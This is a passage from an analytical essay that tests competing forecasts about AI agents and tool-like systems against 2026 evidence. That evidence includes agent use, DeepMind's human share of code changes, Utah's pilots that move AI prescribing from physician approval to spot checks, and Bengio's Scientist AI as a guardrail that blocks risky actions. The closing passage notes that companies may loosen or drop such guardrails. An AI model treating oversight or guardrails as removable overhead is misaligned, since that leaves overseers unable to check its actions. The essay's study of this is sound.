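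The part about long series of actions already looks settled. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (January 2026), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described how agents had read thousands of papers and written reports for him while he went hiking. He estimated that each report would have taken him about a week. Another agent took less than an hour to build a search system for his newsletter archive, which he had been trying to get AI to do for several years. Clark's employer sells these agents, so he is not a typical user. But ordinary software development has changed too. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code.

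Drexler has long stressed that developers can train a model, freeze it and then put it to work, and he considers the frozen model's stability an advantage. So far, developers mostly work this way. But in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive. If Patel is right about the lost productivity, companies have a strong incentive to build models that keep learning after release, and such models would be harder to test in advance.

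CAIS always allowed agents that do limited jobs, so the spread of agents does not by itself favour Gwern over Drexler. It does count against Karnofsky's 2012 expectation that software would mostly stay advisory.

The way companies build agents also doesn't clearly favour either of them. OpenAI made the model behind Codex, its 2025 coding agent, by further training a version of its general reasoning model o3 with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. The general starting point fits Barnett's account better than Drexler's original picture of specialised systems. The reinforcement learning fits Gwern's argument, although he had expected systems that learn from fixed data to fall behind, and Codex's model was built on that kind of learning. The focus on one kind of work fits Drexler's revised view.

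The size of the tasks separates them better. Clark asked for particular reports and a particular search tool, and the agents stopped when they had finished. Drexler says this is what "agentic" systems generally do. But Clark also planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept, and he expected the agents around him to work more and more independently, guided by a general impression of his personality and goals. McCluskey's pizza owner made a similar change when he stopped writing instructions. If plans like Clark's become normal, each job may still be limited while nobody limits the whole stream of jobs. Gwern would expect that, and Drexler's answer would then depend on whether people still choose the larger plans.

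Google DeepMind's figures partly show who makes those choices. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people remain heavily involved, even at a company with strong reasons to automate its own work. It is weaker evidence that they make the strategic decisions, because "steer or contribute" could cover anything from choosing a project to correcting a line. Drexler would expect the human share to fall for routine changes and stay high for decisions about what to build, while Gwern would expect it to fall for both. Testing these predictions would take separate figures for the two kinds of decision, collected over a few years, rather than a single percentage.

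### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah's first pilot shows more clearly how people stop approving each decision an AI makes. In the pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI renews prescriptions without waiting for approval, and reviewers sample about 10% of its decisions. If it renewed 10,000 prescriptions in one class, people would check the first 250 and about 975 of the rest, or roughly 12% in all. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state office that approved the pilot hoped to lighten clinicians' workload and expand patients' access to care.

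In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about this. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

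After 100 patients, nobody has to wait for a doctor, a delay that matters more as the machine gets faster. The doctor's labour becomes cheaper only after 500. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of granting autonomy step by step as evidence builds up, but the early steps provide little evidence. If a physician finds no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be fine for acne creams, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an AI with more dangerous drugs.

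The pilots support Gwern's forecast, since approval gives way to spot checks even in medicine, where he might have expected regulation to slow the change. They are weaker evidence about competition, because the state's stated reasons were workload and access. Drexler can also claim support, because Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments and officials decided what it may do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the arrangement to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal, and it leaves patients free to seek legal remedies if the AI physically harms them. When such agreements end, Drexler's answer will look better if officials use the results to decide how far to extend the AI's authority, and Gwern's will if they keep extending it because everyone else has.

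### A predictor that guards agents

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has revived the non-agentic approach. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that answers questions. Gwern's objection applies fully to Scientist AI as a replacement for agents, because a company that wants a working program won't be satisfied with the probability that a given program would work. Bengio and his colleagues partly avoid this objection by also proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the chance is too high. A guardrail doesn't have to outcompete agents, and this one can check actions far faster than a person can. But it still uses computing power and sometimes blocks a profitable action, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to loosen the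 threshold or leave the guardrail out unless customers, insurers or the law required it.
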